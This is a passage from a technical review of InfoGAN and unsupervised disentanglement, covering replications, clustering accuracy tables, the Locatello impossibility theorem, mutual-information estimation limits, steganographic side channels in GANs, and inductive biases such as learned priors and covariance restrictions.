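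The outcome also depended on how many codes and categories the network had. With a third continuous code, more of the digit's identity moved into the continuous codes. With two categories instead of ten, identity spread into both the continuous codes and the noise, as expected, since two values can't distinguish ten digits. But even with twenty categories, more than enough for ten digits, the continuous codes still held some of the identity information. A more stable type of GAN fixed the problem with the discriminator but not the others.

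Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) had no competing method to promote in *Morpho-MNIST*, and they measured the digits instead of judging them by eye. Their program enlarges each digit, traces the centre line of its strokes, and calculates the stroke length and thickness and the digit's slant, width and height. They trained an InfoGAN with the 2016 codes for 20 passes through the data, without tuning it. Then they calculated how strongly each code was related to each measurement with the other codes held constant.

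One continuous code captured most of the slant, but stroke thickness was spread across several codes. One value of the ten-valued code clearly corresponded to the digit 1, which is narrower than the other digits and needs a shorter stroke. Castro and colleagues found nearly the same relations in real test digits and newly generated ones, so the codes had the same meaning in the generator and the recognition network.

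Castro and colleagues then mixed artificially thinned and thickened digits into the data and added a third continuous code. One code came to control mainly thickness, though it also affected height, since thicker digits tend to be taller. In a second test, they added digits with local swellings or small breaks in the stroke, along with two yes-or-no codes that could have marked these defects. The network did not use the new codes for either defect, and its ten-valued code became less clear. Castro and colleagues warned that their findings might not carry over even to another run of the same set-up.

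In *InfoGAN and beyond*, a Cambridge student poster from about 2023, Calvo Ordoñez, Nikolić and Ujváry again saw the bound rise to 2.3 nats on MNIST. Their ten-valued code controlled the digit, and their continuous codes controlled thickness and tilt. They reported that the CelebA experiment "did not yield expected results" but did not say what went wrong. One failed student project is weak evidence. No code was released for CelebA, so anyone who repeats that experiment has to rebuild it from the paper's appendix.

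Slant is the continuous factor that recurs most reliably. Chen and colleagues, Castro and colleagues, and the Cambridge students all found a code for it. The other continuous code controlled width in Chen and colleagues' 2016 experiment and thickness in the Cambridge run. In Castro and colleagues' first network, it did not capture thickness cleanly.

### How often the categories agree with the labels

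The ten-valued code is easier to check because it sorts images into groups that researchers can compare with the labels. Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues (2018) did this in *ClusterGAN* while testing their own clustering method. For MNIST they ran the software that Chen and colleagues had released. They also ran it on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows ten kinds of clothing and footwear. They gave each group the label of its most common class and measured accuracy as the share of images labelled correctly. This measure is lenient because two groups can get the same label.

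InfoGAN reached an accuracy of 0.89 on MNIST, an error of 11% compared with 5% in the 2016 paper. This was the best of five runs, which Mukherjee and colleagues picked by checking against labels on a separate set of images. One duplicated digit could account for most of the error. If two code values both produced ones and none produced fives, nearly every five would get the wrong label, adding about nine percentage points to the error.

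The table compares InfoGAN with two alternatives from the same tests. The conventional methods column gives the best result in each case from standard clustering algorithms, which don't use a GAN. The GAN without an information term, trained by Mukherjee and colleagues, had a categorical code but no reward for making that code recoverable.

| Data | InfoGAN | Best conventional method | GAN without an information term |
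|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fashion-MNIST, merged into five classes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Pen movements of people writing digits | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gene activity in eight types of cell | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

InfoGAN has a large lead over conventional clustering only on MNIST. Its lead is two to six points on clothing and pen movements, and the conventional method does better on cells. All the methods were given the true number of classes, so none had to infer that there are ten digits. Mukherjee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had little reason to look for settings that suited InfoGAN.

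The right-hand column is surprising because it weakens the 2016 paper's comparison with an ordinary GAN. On MNIST, this network came to draw one digit for each code value, and a separate classifier confirmed that 97% of the generated images showed the digit belonging to their code value. Mukherjee and colleagues had made the noise very quiet, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the 1 that marks the current category was nearly always by far the largest number in the input. They also used a more stable type of GAN and found the code of each real image by a slow search, so the accuracies in the table do not isolate the effect of the information term. But the 97% does not depend on that search, and it shows that a generator can tie a code to digits without any reward for information if the code is prominent enough among its inputs. Chen and colleagues were right that an ordinary GAN does not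 guarantee this.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Stein Latent Optimization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, reran InfoGAN with the same network and settings as its competitors, which again included a method of their own. They measured how well each method's groups agreed with the labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. On Fashion-MNIST, InfoGAN scored 0.64 ± 0.02, slightly better than the 0.59 Mukherjee and colleagues found and close to the 0.66 of Hwang and colleagues' own method. InfoGAN's moderate result on clothing therefore seems repeatable.

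*CoDeGAN* (2021) also lists InfoGAN's accuracy on MNIST as 0.89. This should not count as a further replication, because all three of its scores for InfoGAN are identical to those in *ClusterGAN* and were almost certainly copied from there.

### Colour photographs

The agreement disappears on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, InfoGAN's score fell to 0.03, with no visible spread. Most other methods also did badly, and the best, which was the team's own, reached only 0.34. According to *CoDeGAN*, every unsupervised method fails on CIFAR-10, with accuracy close to the 0.1 expected from guessing. *Improving ClusterGAN Using Self-Augmented Information Maximization of Disentangling Latent Spaces* (2021) puts ClusterGAN itself at 15.9%.

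Poor images might explain part of this, because the recognition network learned its codes from them. Hwang and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. InfoGAN scored 82 on CIFAR-10, against 21 for their own method. But image quality cannot be the whole explanation, because CD-GAN, the method that *CoDeGAN* introduces, had a much better distance of 34 in the same tests and its groups agreed with the labels no better than InfoGAN's did.

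Mukherjee and colleagues looked at what the groups contained. When they trained their own method, ClusterGAN, on CIFAR-10, one code value produced images with blue backgrounds and another produced mostly white ones. Blue backgrounds are common to aeroplanes, birds and ships, so the grouping was consistent and easy to name, but it mixed images with different labels. They concluded that an unsupervised model groups images by whatever separates them most easily, and that nothing pushes it towards the meaning of the labels. ClusterGAN differs from InfoGAN, but both reward a categorical code for being recoverable from the image. Hwang and colleagues added a training term for colour images to stop their codes from learning features such as background colour.

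InfoGAN's own SVHN result follows the same pattern. People label these images by the digit in the centre, but the only ten-valued code that Chen and colleagues illustrated controlled the digits at the edges. MNIST images have blank backgrounds, so the easy visual differences are in the shape of the digit. The code value that Castro and colleagues linked to the digit 1 also went with narrow shapes and short strokes. Digits like that in MNIST are mostly ones, so a code for narrow shapes would match the labels almost as well as a code for the digit.

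## Does high mutual information guarantee an interpretable code?

High mutual information does not guarantee an interpretable code. Chen and colleagues introduced the latent code as the part of the input that "will target the salient structured semantic features" of the data, but a great many meaningless codes also maximise mutual information, because they can be fully recovered from the generated data. We can count these codes in a small invented dataset.

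### A hundred images

Suppose a dataset has 100 equally likely images, showing ten digits at each of ten slants numbered 0 to 9. Three generators each take a ten-valued code and a ten-valued noise variable. In the first, the code sets the digit and the noise sets the slant. In the second, the code sets the slant and the noise sets the digit. In the third, the noise sets the slant, and the generator picks the digit for which (digit + slant) mod 10, the last digit of the sum, equals the code.

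When the code is 3, the third generator draws a 3 at slant 0, a 2 at slant 1, a 1 at slant 2, a 0 at slant 3, a 9 at slant 4 and so on. Each digit and each slant appears once in these ten images, so learning that the code is 3 gives no information about the digit alone or the slant alone.

| What the code stands for | Information shared with the image (nats) | With the digit alone | With the slant alone |
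|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Slant | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| (Digit + slant) mod 10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0 |

All three generators produce each of the 100 images equally often, so the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and $V$ is $-\ln 4$. In all three, $Q$ can recover the code from the image with certainty. The full InfoGAN objective is therefore $-\ln 4 - \lambda \ln 10$ for each generator, so they score the same for every value of $\lambda$.

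Any way of sorting the 100 images into ten groups of ten gives a code with the same mutual information, since the code can determine the group and the noise can determine the image within it. There are more than $10^{85}$ such groupings. One sorts the images by digit and another by slant, but most have no short description.

A latent traversal can make the third code look much better than it is. If the noise holds the slant at 2, stepping the code from 0 to 9 draws the digits 8, 9, 0, 1 and so on up to 7, all leaning the same way. Anyone who saw only this row would call it a digit code. A second row, with the slant held at 5, starts with a 5 instead of an 8, which shows that the same code value can draw different digits.

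Adding codes does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose one code encodes the slant and another encodes the sum. The two are statistically independent and together identify every image, so they carry 4.61 nats, the maximum for 100 equally likely images. Yet the sum code gives no information about the digit unless you also know the slant.

### Continuous codes

The mixed generator described earlier, whose two inputs each changed both slant and thickness, is the continuous version of this problem. It turned the axes of the input space by 45 degrees and flipped one of them. This worked because the inputs followed independent bell curves, which together look the same from every direction. InfoGAN's continuous codes are uniform between -1 and 1, so a pair of them fills a square, and a square turned by 45 degrees no longer fits inside the original. Uniform codes therefore rule out this turn, but that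 may not be enough to fix the axes.

Locatello and colleagues proved that they do not. Their Theorem 1 concerns any set of $d > 1$ continuous latent variables that are independent, so that their joint density is a product:

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i)$$

For any such distribution there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and for which, almost everywhere,

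$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

This second condition means a small change in any old variable changes every new one. Locatello and colleagues call the two sets of variables completely entangled.

The proof converts the variables into bell curves, rotates them and converts them back:

$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g$$

The steps run from right to left. First, $g$ replaces each variable with its percentile, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. Then $h$ replaces each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve. The matrix $A$ is a rotation or reflection, so its outputs are still independent and still follow the standard bell curve. Because $A$ has no zero entries, each output depends on every input. The last two steps undo $h$ and $g$, but they act on each variable separately, so they don't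 undo the mixing. Infinitely many matrices meet these conditions, and each gives a different $f$.

In this example, the same 45-degree mixture $A$ as before mixes two uniform codes, one for slant and one for width. An image with a slant of 0.5 and a width of 0 gets new codes as follows.

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Original codes (slant, width) | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Percentiles | 0.75 | 0.50 |
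| Bell-curve values | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| After mixing | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Percentiles | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| New codes | 0.37 | 0.37 |

If the width rises to 0.5 while the slant stays the same, the new codes become 0.66 and 0. Both codes have changed, although only one property of the image has. But they are still independent and uniform between -1 and 1.

A generator could take the new codes, convert them back to slant and width, and draw the image as before. It would produce the same images at the same rates. The mutual information between codes and images would also be the same, because smooth invertible changes of variables don't alter it, as *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) points out. If the image determines the codes exactly, the squared error that InfoGAN uses in practice is zero for both generators. If the codes can't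 be recovered exactly, the errors may differ and favour one generator over the other.

High mutual information does not guarantee that a single continuous code is interpretable either. The theorem applies to all of a generator's continuous inputs, including the noise variables, so $f$ can mix the code with the noise. If the image also reveals the noise variable, as it reveals slant in the 100-image example, $Q$ can still recover the mixed code.

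An unsupervised method therefore cannot tell from the images alone which variables generated them. Suppose it produces a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. The same images could have come from a process whose real variables were $f(z)$, and with respect to those the representation is completely entangled. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) note in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data, which would be enough for a simple supervised method to learn the right labels.

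### An older result about mixed signals

Researchers in signal processing had already run into this problem. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from mixtures, such as the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones in one room. If each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices, the sources can be recovered, up to their order and scale, as long as at most one of them follows a bell curve. The hope about the turned square is justified for such weighted sums, because weighted sums of independent uniform variables are generally not independent, so requiring independence identifies the right axes.

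In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that this guarantee no longer holds when the mixing can be nonlinear. With two recorded signals, one can replace each value of the first with its percentile, and each value of the second with its percentile among the cases where the first signal had the same value. The two resulting variables are always independent, whatever the sources were. Starting from the second signal instead generally gives a different pair that is also independent, so independence alone is not enough to identify the true sources.

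Locatello and colleagues acknowledged this precedent and described their impossibility result as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true. They regarded the explicit construction of latent variables completely entangled with each other as new. They also noted that the result is intuitive for Gaussian distributions, and that it is interesting because it also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as the uniform.

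### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem applies to continuous variables with densities, so it does not cover InfoGAN's ten-valued codes. The 100-image example shows the same thing for those codes. The theorem also assumes that the variables are independent. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent variables but did not prove one.

The theorem's most important limit is that it allows arbitrary generative models. The function $f$ exists mathematically, but a neural network with a particular architecture and training procedure may be very unlikely to learn a generator that contains it. Locatello and colleagues said that their theorem does not make disentangling impossible in practice, because real data may have structure that a method could exploit. They argued that this requires inductive biases in both the model, so that it favours some solutions over others, and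 the data, so that the favoured solutions are the true ones. InfoGAN's successes on MNIST are therefore compatible with the theorem, but something other than the information term must explain why the codes matched slant rather than a mixture of factors.

Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, looked for such a bias in the appearance of images. They started with a model of rendered rooms in which one code controlled wall colour and another controlled floor colour. They then rotated the two axes by various angles and used an image-recognition network to measure the distance between neighbouring pictures along each traversal. The total distance was lowest when each axis controlled one colour. The rotated codes were statistically equivalent to the originals but produced more complicated visual changes.

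This gives a reason to prefer the original axes without needing labels. It does not contradict the theorem, because a preference for visually simple changes is an inductive bias, and InfoGAN's objective does not include it. It would not settle every case, though. Zhu and colleagues point out that one can describe a colour by its red, green and blue components or by its hue, saturation and brightness. People use both descriptions, and a model has no information about which one its user wants.

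Another way to resolve the ambiguity is to add some supervision. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reported that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets, even when the labels were imprecise. He also described a setting with weaker supervision, in which nobody observes the factors directly but the data still determine them. The ambiguity is very large in theory, but fairly little supervision can resolve it if someone already knows which factors they want.

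### Codes that people cannot see

The codes discussed so far have all at least controlled something visible, but high mutual information doesn't require this. It depends on what a decoder could extract from the pixels, which may include patterns people don't notice. For example, a generator could mark each code value with a faint pattern that $Q$ can easily detect. The discriminator would penalise the pattern only if it made the generated images detectably different from real ones.

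The most direct evidence comes from *Generative Steganography Network* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which describes a face generator designed to hide data. The generator uses InfoGAN's information term, with random bits in place of the latent code. A decoder recovered 97.5% of the 16,384 bits in each image, but changing the bits altered only fine details such as texture and edges. That accuracy implies at least 9,400 nats of mutual information, about 4,000 times as much as a perfect digit code carries, yet the bits mean nothing to a viewer. Because Wei and colleagues built the network to conceal its input, the result shows that the objective permits invisible codes, but not that an ordinary InfoGAN would learn them.

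Hidden information has also appeared unintentionally in a related model called CycleGAN. It trains two networks to translate between two kinds of image, so that translating an image and then reversing the translation returns the original. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained one on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The photographs reconstructed from the model's maps were almost identical to the originals, even though a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the right places although the roof was plain grey on the map.

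Chu and colleagues found the missing details in the map itself, as a faint signal that varied rapidly from pixel to pixel. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise had little effect, so most of the information was not in the visible map. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to produce a chosen photograph. Chu and colleagues took this as a sign that the two networks were cooperating, with the second becoming more sensitive to the first one's faint signals.

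InfoGAN's generator and $Q$ cooperate in the same way, so the warning applies to them, though the pressure to hide information is weaker. CycleGAN had to fit an entire photograph into a map with no visible place for most of it, whereas a ten-valued code needs only 2.30 nats, which a digit's shape can easily hold. InfoGAN's published traversals also show that many codes have visible effects. The risk is greater for codes that nobody has illustrated, because their contribution to the bound doesn't show that a person could see what they do.

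Another comparison comes from communication games, in which one network sends a message about an image and a second network uses the message to pick out that image from a pair. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained networks on pictures of ordinary things and then tested them on random noise. The networks still did very well on a task where guessing would be right half the time. Noise contains no dogs or chairs, so they must have been able to succeed by comparing low-level properties of the input.

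*Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) found a different result when it repeated the test on networks that had learned to communicate about photographs. All of the pairs performed at chance on noise. The two experiments used different networks and training, so they do not show which difference mattered. But they do show that networks can succeed at passing information by using quite different features, and that a test on meaningless inputs can help distinguish these features.

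The same thing can happen in learned behaviour. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) describes simulated robots trained so that a predictor could tell from their movements which code, or "skill", they were following. A robot could satisfy this objective by lifting one foot 9 centimetres for one skill and 10 for another, a difference the predictor could detect but a person would hardly notice. In an example from the experiments, the robot turned clockwise whichever skill it was given. The remedy was to add noise to the predictor's input so that it could detect only larger differences between skills. A similar check would suit InfoGAN. If slight noise or JPEG compression stops $Q$ from recovering a code, the code probably depends on details that people do not see.

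### Is the trouble in the measurement?

A possible defence of mutual information is that the goal is sound but the estimates are poor. Estimating it is certainly hard. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that take $N$ samples and return a number that is below the true information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They proved that, for $N \geq 50$, any such method will with at least 96% probability return no more than

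$$2 \ln N + 5$$

With a million samples, this limit is about 33 nats. Certifying 100 bits (69 nats) would require around $9 \times 10^{13}$ samples.

The reason is similar to the birthday paradox. If a variable has many more than $N^2$ equally likely values, a sample of $N$ will probably contain no repeats. But a sample without repeats looks much the same whether there are a few times $N^2$ possible values or infinitely many. In the smaller case the entropy is only a little above $2 \ln N$, and information cannot exceed entropy, so a cautious method cannot guarantee more information than that. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information to be certified.

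InfoGAN mostly avoids this difficulty. A ten-valued code has at most 2.30 nats, far below the limit for any realistic sample. More importantly, the limit applies to methods that must work without knowing the distributions. In InfoGAN, $H(c)$ is known exactly, and the rest of the bound is an average log-probability, a kind of average that McAllester and Stratos showed is not subject to the same limit. An InfoGAN user can be confident that a code carries 2.30 nats. But in the 100-image example, the digit, the slant and their sum still score the same even though the measurement is perfect.

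Tschannen and colleagues tested the defence more directly by asking whether better estimates of mutual information give better representations. They split MNIST digits into top and bottom halves and trained two encoders, one for each half, to raise a lower bound on the mutual information between their outputs. Then they measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the digit from the encoded top half. With the raw pixels of the top half, accuracy was about 85%.

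In one experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that were invertible by design. These lose no information, so the true mutual information was at its maximum before training and could not change. The estimated bound and the classifier's accuracy still rose during training, so an increase in information cannot explain the improvement. They then trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier became much less accurate than it was on raw pixels, even though the mutual information was still at its maximum. They compared this to lossless image compression, which preserves everything in the image, although a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed file's bits than on the pixels.

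The next experiment varied the critic, the part of the method that judges whether two encoded halves belong together. A more flexible critic can bring the bound closer to the true mutual information. The most flexible critic gave the highest value on one of the two bounds tested, but its representations were barely better than raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the lowest value and the best representations. This suggests that a stronger $Q$ would not necessarily improve InfoGAN's codes, and might make it easier for the generator to use patterns that people cannot interpret. This is an extrapolation, because Tschannen and colleagues studied encoders of real images and scored them by classification, without checking whether single dimensions matched single concepts.

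They also trained a convolutional encoder and a plain encoder without convolutional layers to the same value of the information bound, first 2 nats and then 4. The convolutional encoder produced clearly better representations, although both networks reached about 94% accuracy when trained with labels instead.

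## What makes the codes interpretable when they are?

The information term gives a digit code and a meaningless code the same score, so something else must favour the digit code. Part of the explanation is that Chen and colleagues chose their MNIST codes to suit the factors they expected to find, including ten categories for the ten digits. This required knowledge of the data, though no labels.

### The prior as a hint

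The designer also fixes the distribution of the codes, called the prior, before training. InfoGAN's ten-valued code takes each value a tenth of the time. If the code is recoverable and the generated images match the data, the code must sort the data into ten groups of equal size. The digits in MNIST are about equally common, so sorting by digit meets this requirement.

Sorting by digit stops working when some digits are rarer than others. In *Elastic-InfoGAN*, Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019) made 50 unbalanced versions of MNIST. In one of them, 14.7% of the images were zeros and only 3.3% were twos. A code value that occurs 10% of the time cannot account for all the zeros, and a code value for twos would have to produce something else about two thirds of the time. Even with the best pairing of code values and digits, at most 80.5% of generated images could show the right digit, however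 well the network trains.

A uniform prior can rule out a digit code, but it can't select one over a slant code. Slant can be divided into ten equal groups in any dataset, because the boundaries can go wherever they are needed.

### What happens when the network learns the frequencies

Elastic-InfoGAN makes two changes to InfoGAN. One is to learn the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ of the code values during training. The difficulty is that a slight change in a probability usually leaves a random draw unchanged, so training has no gradient to follow. Ojha and colleagues replaced the draw with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax:

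$$c_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers from a fixed distribution. With $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the result is nearly always close to 1 in one position and close to 0 in the others, but it changes smoothly with the probabilities.

The other change is a contrastive loss, which trains $Q$ on real images as well as generated ones. The program makes an altered copy of each real image. For MNIST it rotates the digit by up to 10 degrees and zooms by up to 10%, and for rendered cars and chairs it also uses mirror images and crops. It then adjusts $Q$ to lower

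$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i, f_j)/\tau'\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\big(\text{sim}(f_i, f_k)/\tau'\big)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the list of features that $Q$ computes for an image, $f_j$ is the list for its altered copy, and $\text{sim}$ measures how alike two lists are. The loss is low when an image resembles its own copy more than it resembles the other images in the batch.

Ojha and colleagues tested these changes separately. They generated 1,000 images for each code value, labelled them with a classifier, and calculated the normalised mutual information between code values and labels. The faces came from videos of 40 people, with 53 to 695 images per person. The last column covers rendered cars, aeroplanes, bowls, cans and rifles.

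| Code frequencies | Contrastive loss | MNIST | Faces | Cars | Chairs | Five object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as in InfoGAN | No | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| True class frequencies | No | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Learned | No | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| True class frequencies | Yes | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Learned (Elastic-InfoGAN) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

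Using the true frequencies as the prior made no clear difference by itself. Scores rose slightly on MNIST and faces and were lower on the other three datasets, but all five differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs that used the true frequencies. The wrong prior was therefore probably not the main problem.

Learned frequencies did help on MNIST and faces, which is odd, because the true frequencies should be the best ones to learn. Ojha and colleagues suggested that near-duplicate images add little variety, so a class may effectively be smaller than its image count. Another possible explanation is that fixed frequencies make it harder to match code values to digits. The code value sampled 3.3% of the time has to end up representing the digit that makes up 3.3% of the images, and an early mismatch may be hard to undo. A learned frequency can instead adapt to whichever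 digit its code value generates. Ojha and colleagues found that training was difficult when the initial frequencies were very uneven, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

On cars and chairs, the large gains came only with the contrastive loss. Without it, some code values produced different car models in the same pose. Grouping by pose is as consistent as grouping by model, but Ojha and colleagues wanted groups by model. Their alterations, such as mirroring a car so that it faced the other way, trained the network to ignore those differences. No one labelled the cars, but someone had to decide that the codes should group them by model rather than direction.

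### Does the form of Q favour separate factors?

For continuous codes, another possible source of interpretability is the restricted form of $Q$. In the released MNIST code, $Q$ describes each continuous code with a separate bell curve of variance 1. Lin and colleagues worked out what this restriction does to the objective. When $Q$ is as good as the restriction allows, the bound becomes

$$\max_Q L_I = I(c;x) - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(P(c|x)\,\big\|\,\textstyle\prod_i N(\nu_i(x), 1)\big)\Big]$$

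where $\nu_i(x)$ is the average value of code $i$ among the inputs that could have produced the image $x$, and $N(\nu_i(x),1)$ is a bell curve centred there. Lin and colleagues called the subtracted term an implicit bias. It penalises generators for which the true posterior differs from a product of separate unit-variance bell curves. They warned that it might have unintended effects on disentanglement.

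The bias might favour separate factors, since the product treats the codes separately. The FactorVAE score tests whether holding one factor fixed also holds one particular code nearly fixed. When Lin and colleagues gave $Q$ a full covariance matrix, this score fell to 0.2, the minimum for five codes. That seems to support the hypothesis, but the full matrix also let the variances shrink to zero, and the resulting breakdown in training could explain the entire fall.

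A short calculation settles part of the question. With unit variances, raising $L_I$ means lowering the squared error $\mathbb{E}\,\|c - \mu(x)\|^2$, added up over the codes. Take any rotation $R$ and define new codes, a new generator and a new recognition network by

$$c' = Rc, \qquad G'(z,c') = G(z, R^{-1}c'), \qquad \mu'(x) = R\,\mu(x)$$

A rotation does not change lengths, so

$$\|c' - \mu'(x)\|^2 = \|R\,(c - \mu(x))\|^2 = \|c - \mu(x)\|^2$$

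For example, rotating two codes by 45 degrees changes errors of 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28 and 0.14, but the sum of their squares is still 0.10. If the codes follow independent standard normal distributions, the rotation also leaves the distribution of images unchanged, so the full objective is the same for both sets of axes. The bias that Lin and colleagues identified therefore doesn't by itself make the codes more likely to capture separate factors.

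Uniform codes, which Lin and colleagues also used, do rule out a 45-degree turn, and the discriminator enforces this. Suppose one code sets slant and another sets width, and both cover the full range found in the data. If the generator's axes turn by 45 degrees, codes drawn uniformly from a square produce combinations of slant and width that fill a diamond. About 17% of the images then have a slant or width outside the range in the data, and digits that are both very slanted and very wide never appear. The discriminator can detect both faults. Only quarter turns and mirror images of the square avoid these faults, and they only reorder the codes or flip their signs.

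The uniform prior still allows the nonlinear mixtures in Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Squared error can count slightly against these mixtures. A smooth mixture of two codes that keeps them uniform must preserve area, so if it stretches the square by a factor $s$ in one direction, it must squeeze it by $1/s$ in another. Suppose $Q$'s errors are small and have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The total squared error then changes from $2\sigma^2$ to

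$$\Big(s^2 + \frac{1}{s^2}\Big)\sigma^2 \;\geq\; 2\sigma^2$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $s = 2$, the squared error rises from 0.020 to 0.043, which lowers $L_I$ by only about 0.011. The effect disappears if the codes are perfectly recoverable. If the errors are larger in some directions than others, and this pattern varies across the square, some mixtures can have a lower squared error than the original codes.

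### Why learned variances are different

If $Q$ can learn a separate variance for each code, it does have preferred axes, even with bell-curve codes. Suppose the errors in two codes are independent, with variances of 0.01 and 0.04. After a 45-degree turn, both variances are 0.025 and the errors are correlated, which $Q$ cannot describe. The best attainable $L_I$ falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.025 \times 0.025}{0.01 \times 0.04} \approx 0.22 \text{ nats}$$

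The version of InfoGAN with learned standard deviations, described in Chen and colleagues' appendix, would therefore favour some orientations of the latent axes over others, unlike the released MNIST code. This depends on some latent codes being harder to recover than others, because rotating the axes would make no difference if the two variances were equal.

VAEs normally learn these variances. *Disentangling Disentanglement* (2024) explains that when a VAE's decoder is linear, restricting the covariance to be diagonal (separate variances and no correlations) selects solutions in which each latent dimension maps to an independent factor. The same restriction approximately favours such solutions in nonlinear VAEs.

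Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested this by removing the restriction from a β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier weight on the $D_{KL}$ penalty. They replaced the model's diagonal distribution with a more flexible one and trained each version ten times on two sets of synthetic images, dSprites and 3DShapes. With the flexible distribution, the average FactorVAE score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 on dSprites and from 0.84 to 0.71 on 3DShapes. A stricter score, which is high when each code helps to predict only one factor, fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes.

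This is better evidence than the full-covariance experiment because training did not break down. But it comes from VAEs, whose decoders have to rebuild images from codes with added noise, whereas InfoGAN's generator receives its codes without noise. The fixed variances in the MNIST code also remove the preference.

### Shared layers, convolution and smoothness

The network architecture may also influence which codes the model learns. $Q$ shares layers with the discriminator, and these layers have to learn what real images look like. $Q$ might therefore be more likely to infer codes from strokes and shapes than from faint patterns that no real image contains. But Chen and colleagues gave only a computational reason for sharing the layers and did not compare this arrangement with a separate $Q$, so the benefit for interpretability is a conjecture.

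The evidence for convolution is more direct. Tschannen and colleagues' convolutional encoder did better than their plain one, though they did not test generators.

Lin and colleagues showed that training details can matter a great deal. By making adversarial training more stable, they raised the FactorVAE score of an InfoGAN implementation on dSprites from a reported 0.59 to an average of 0.82 over 50 new runs. They kept the information term the same but used different learning rates for the networks and added spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change when its input changes slightly. Because they changed several things together, the result does not show whether the smoother discriminator was responsible for the improvement.

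Smoothness in the generator might help explain why a ten-valued code so often corresponds to digits. The noise variables are continuous, and a neural network's output normally changes continuously with its input. Any two images the generator makes with the same code value are therefore connected by a continuous path of images it can also make with that value. If the value stands for sevens, the path can run through sevens of different slants and widths. If it stands for one degree of slant, the path from one digit to another has to pass through shapes that are often not digits, which the discriminator penalises. The code for (digit + slant) mod 10 would have the same problem.

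This argument gives a reason to prefer digits without relying on labels, but it describes a tendency at most, because a network can move quickly from one digit to another and produce few intermediate shapes. Ojha and colleagues also found that a code with learned frequencies sometimes grouped MNIST digits by rotation.

### When do the data determine the latent variables?

Researchers have proved that the true latent variables are identifiable under certain extra assumptions. One approach is to observe an auxiliary variable alongside the image, such as a class label or the time of a recording. The best-known example is the identifiable VAE, which Khemakhem and colleagues introduced in 2020. It assumes that the latent variables are independent once the auxiliary variable is known.

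The auxiliary variable helps by adding conditions that a mixture must satisfy. Suppose we know who wrote each digit, and writers differ in how much their slant and width vary. A mixture of slant and width might keep the overall distribution unchanged, but it would also have to fit each writer's distribution. If the writers differ in enough ways, no real mixture can do this. Training can still fail despite this guarantee. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, cite later work in which identifiable VAEs sometimes ignored the observations.

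A different approach restricts how the factors affect the image. Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, assume local isometry:

$$J(z)^T J(z) = I$$

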